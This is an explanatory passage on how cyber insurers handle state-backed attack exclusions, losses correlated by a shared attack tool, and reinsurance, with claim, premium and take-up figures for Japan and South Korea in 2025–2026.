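Insurers have long excluded war damage because no premium could cover it. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide from Ukraine in 2017, showed how hard it can be to apply that exclusion to cyberattacks. The United States and its allies blamed Russia for the attack. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers invoked their war exclusions. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, finding that the old wording did not apply to this kind of attack on a company outside any military action.

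Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had by then ordered its members to write clearer exclusions. Since March 2023, their stand-alone cyber policies have had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself, and insurers may exclude more. The policies must also set out how the insurer and the policyholder will decide whether a state was responsible. Some model clauses give most weight to the view of the government of the country where the damaged computers are. If that government has not taken a position, they let the insurer rely on a reasonable inference.

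Under a broad exclusion, whether the insurer pays can depend on who is blamed for the attack. If two companies lost the same data to attackers using the same copy of ARTEX, the insurer might have to pay the one attacked by an ordinary criminal but not the one attacked by Vapor Panda, the group that CrowdStrike links to China. Under the minimum Lloyd's exclusion, both might be covered, because a theft from one company rarely impairs a country's ability to function.

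The public evidence on the Korean bank attacks would not justify such an exclusion, because none of it shows that a state was involved. The GMO breach is less clear because investigators are considering a North Korean group, but the company's insurance arrangements are not public. The insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so a finding of "moderate confidence" may not be enough, though uncertainty can still delay payment. A government that publicly blames another state may also unintentionally weaken its own companies' claims.

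It is unclear how common such exclusions are in Japanese and Korean policies. They could matter in South Korea even where the local policy has none. Hong reports in *해킹 터지면 '반짝' 관심⋯사이버 보험 실제 수요는 제자리걸음* (2026) that South Korean insurers depend heavily on foreign reinsurers, which are companies that insure other insurers. If the reinsurer excludes a state-backed attack and the local insurer does not, the local insurer has to bear the whole loss.

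### Why one cheap tool worries insurers

Insurance works best when losses are independent. One customer's kitchen fire does not make a fire in another city more likely, so an insurer with many customers can predict its total claims fairly well. A free tool that can attack hundreds of companies at once makes many simultaneous losses more likely.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance of a 100 million yen claim in a year. It expects ten claims a year, costing 1 billion yen. If the claims are independent, a year with more than 20 claims will happen less than once in 500 years on average. Now suppose the chance is 0.5 percent in nine years out of ten, but 5.5 percent in the tenth because a new tool spreads. The long-run average is still ten claims a year, but in the bad year the insurer should expect about 55, costing 5.5 billion yen.

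Finding more customers does not solve this problem. If claims are independent, growing from 1,000 to 10,000 customers cuts the typical forecast error from about 31 percent of the expected total to 10 percent. In the example with the shared tool, the error stays at around 150 percent because the bad year affects the new customers too. The insurer has to hold more capital, charge more, lower its limits or pass some of the risk to a reinsurer.

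Shared suppliers and software have the same effect. The intrusion at Scala reached Daiwa Securities, Citizen Watch and Sompo Japan, which itself sells cyber insurance, and the PHP flaws threatened websites in many countries at once. ARTEX links losses less closely, because each target must still have a weakness it can exploit. Most of the targeting Microsoft studied failed, so companies with well-maintained systems may add little to the insurer's risk. Insuring customers in several countries would help against a campaign aimed only at Japan, but less against a tool that criminals everywhere can download.

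Whether attacks share an attacker can affect how much an insurer recovers from its reinsurer. For example, a reinsurer might cover only the part of a single event's losses above 1 billion yen. An insurer that paid twenty claims of 100 million yen each would then recover 1 billion yen if the claims counted as one event, but nothing if they counted as twenty. A contract might group claims by attacker, software flaw or period, but the use of the same free tool is a weak basis for treating separate crimes as one event.

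### Claims, premiums and coverage

The autumn's attacks quickly increased claims to Japanese insurers. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claim notifications in October, and Sompo's claims ran at 2.5 times the previous year's average. These figures, announced on 19 November, include claims unrelated to ARTEX, and the companies did not give the amounts paid. Tokio Marine expected its losses to stay within its annual plan and its cyber business to remain profitable, but it might cap payouts or tighten terms for riskier customers.

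| Measure | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | About 345,000 in fiscal 2025, up from 26,000 in 2016 | 6,546 in force at five large insurers, January–September 2026 |
| Take-up | 8.8% of small and medium-sized firms, 2025 | 6.9% in a 2025 survey of 300 security staff |
| Premiums | No figure since October | 52.2 billion won, January–September 2026, up 40% |
| Claims since October | 2.5 to 3 times normal at two large insurers | No figure |

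The Japanese policy count comes from IT Home's *网络攻击、数据泄露频发，日本企业投保网络安全保险需求激增* (2026), which summarises an ITmedia report. The Korean take-up rate comes from Hong's *일상화된 AI 해킹⋯"기업 보안 역량 따라 보험료 차등화해야"* (2026). The Japanese and Korean take-up rates come from different kinds of survey, so they do not show that Japanese companies are better insured than Korean ones. About half of the small-business owners in the Japanese survey had never heard of cyber insurance.

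Reports also differ on insurance limits in Japan. IT Home reports that many companies choose 500 million to 1 billion yen, while Claims Journal puts the standard range at about 100 million to several hundred million. Limits in either range would cover a typical small ransomware case. Police found that recovery cost more than 10 million yen in about 60 percent of the cases they surveyed, and more than 100 million in several.

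The 40 percent rise in Korean premiums came too early for the October attacks to have had much effect on it. It also came from a few large buyers, since the number of policies in force grew by only 3.9 percent. Hong reports that package policies made up 7 percent of new contracts but 73 percent of premiums. Premiums for compulsory privacy liability insurance fell by 2.7 percent in the first half of the year, according to ETNEWS's *공공재 전락한 '개인정보'…걸음마도 못 뗀 한국 '사이버보험'* (2026). An insurance industry official told Hong that smaller companies tend to ask about cover after a big hack and then lose interest, mainly because of the cost.

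Insurers could encourage these companies to improve their security by charging careful ones less. Kwak Hoon of the Korean Fire Protection Association said in November that nothing yet directly connected a company's security to its premium rate. In Japan, Sompo is trying to prevent attacks by offering policyholders continuous scans of their internet-facing systems since 1 December, while uninsured companies can have one basic check, FinWave Japan reports in *損保ジャパンなど3社、サイバー保険契約者へASM提供を12月1日から開始* (2026). Trend Micro provides the technology and gains potential customers. The scans can find a forgotten server, but they may miss a page like Shinhan's and do not necessarily cover a supplier like Scala.

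US insurers reported 20 percent more cyber claims in 2025, but cyber insurance prices kept falling into early 2026, according to Hinton (2026) in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. The number of policies grew by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell, though insurers paid out a larger share of their premiums than the year before.
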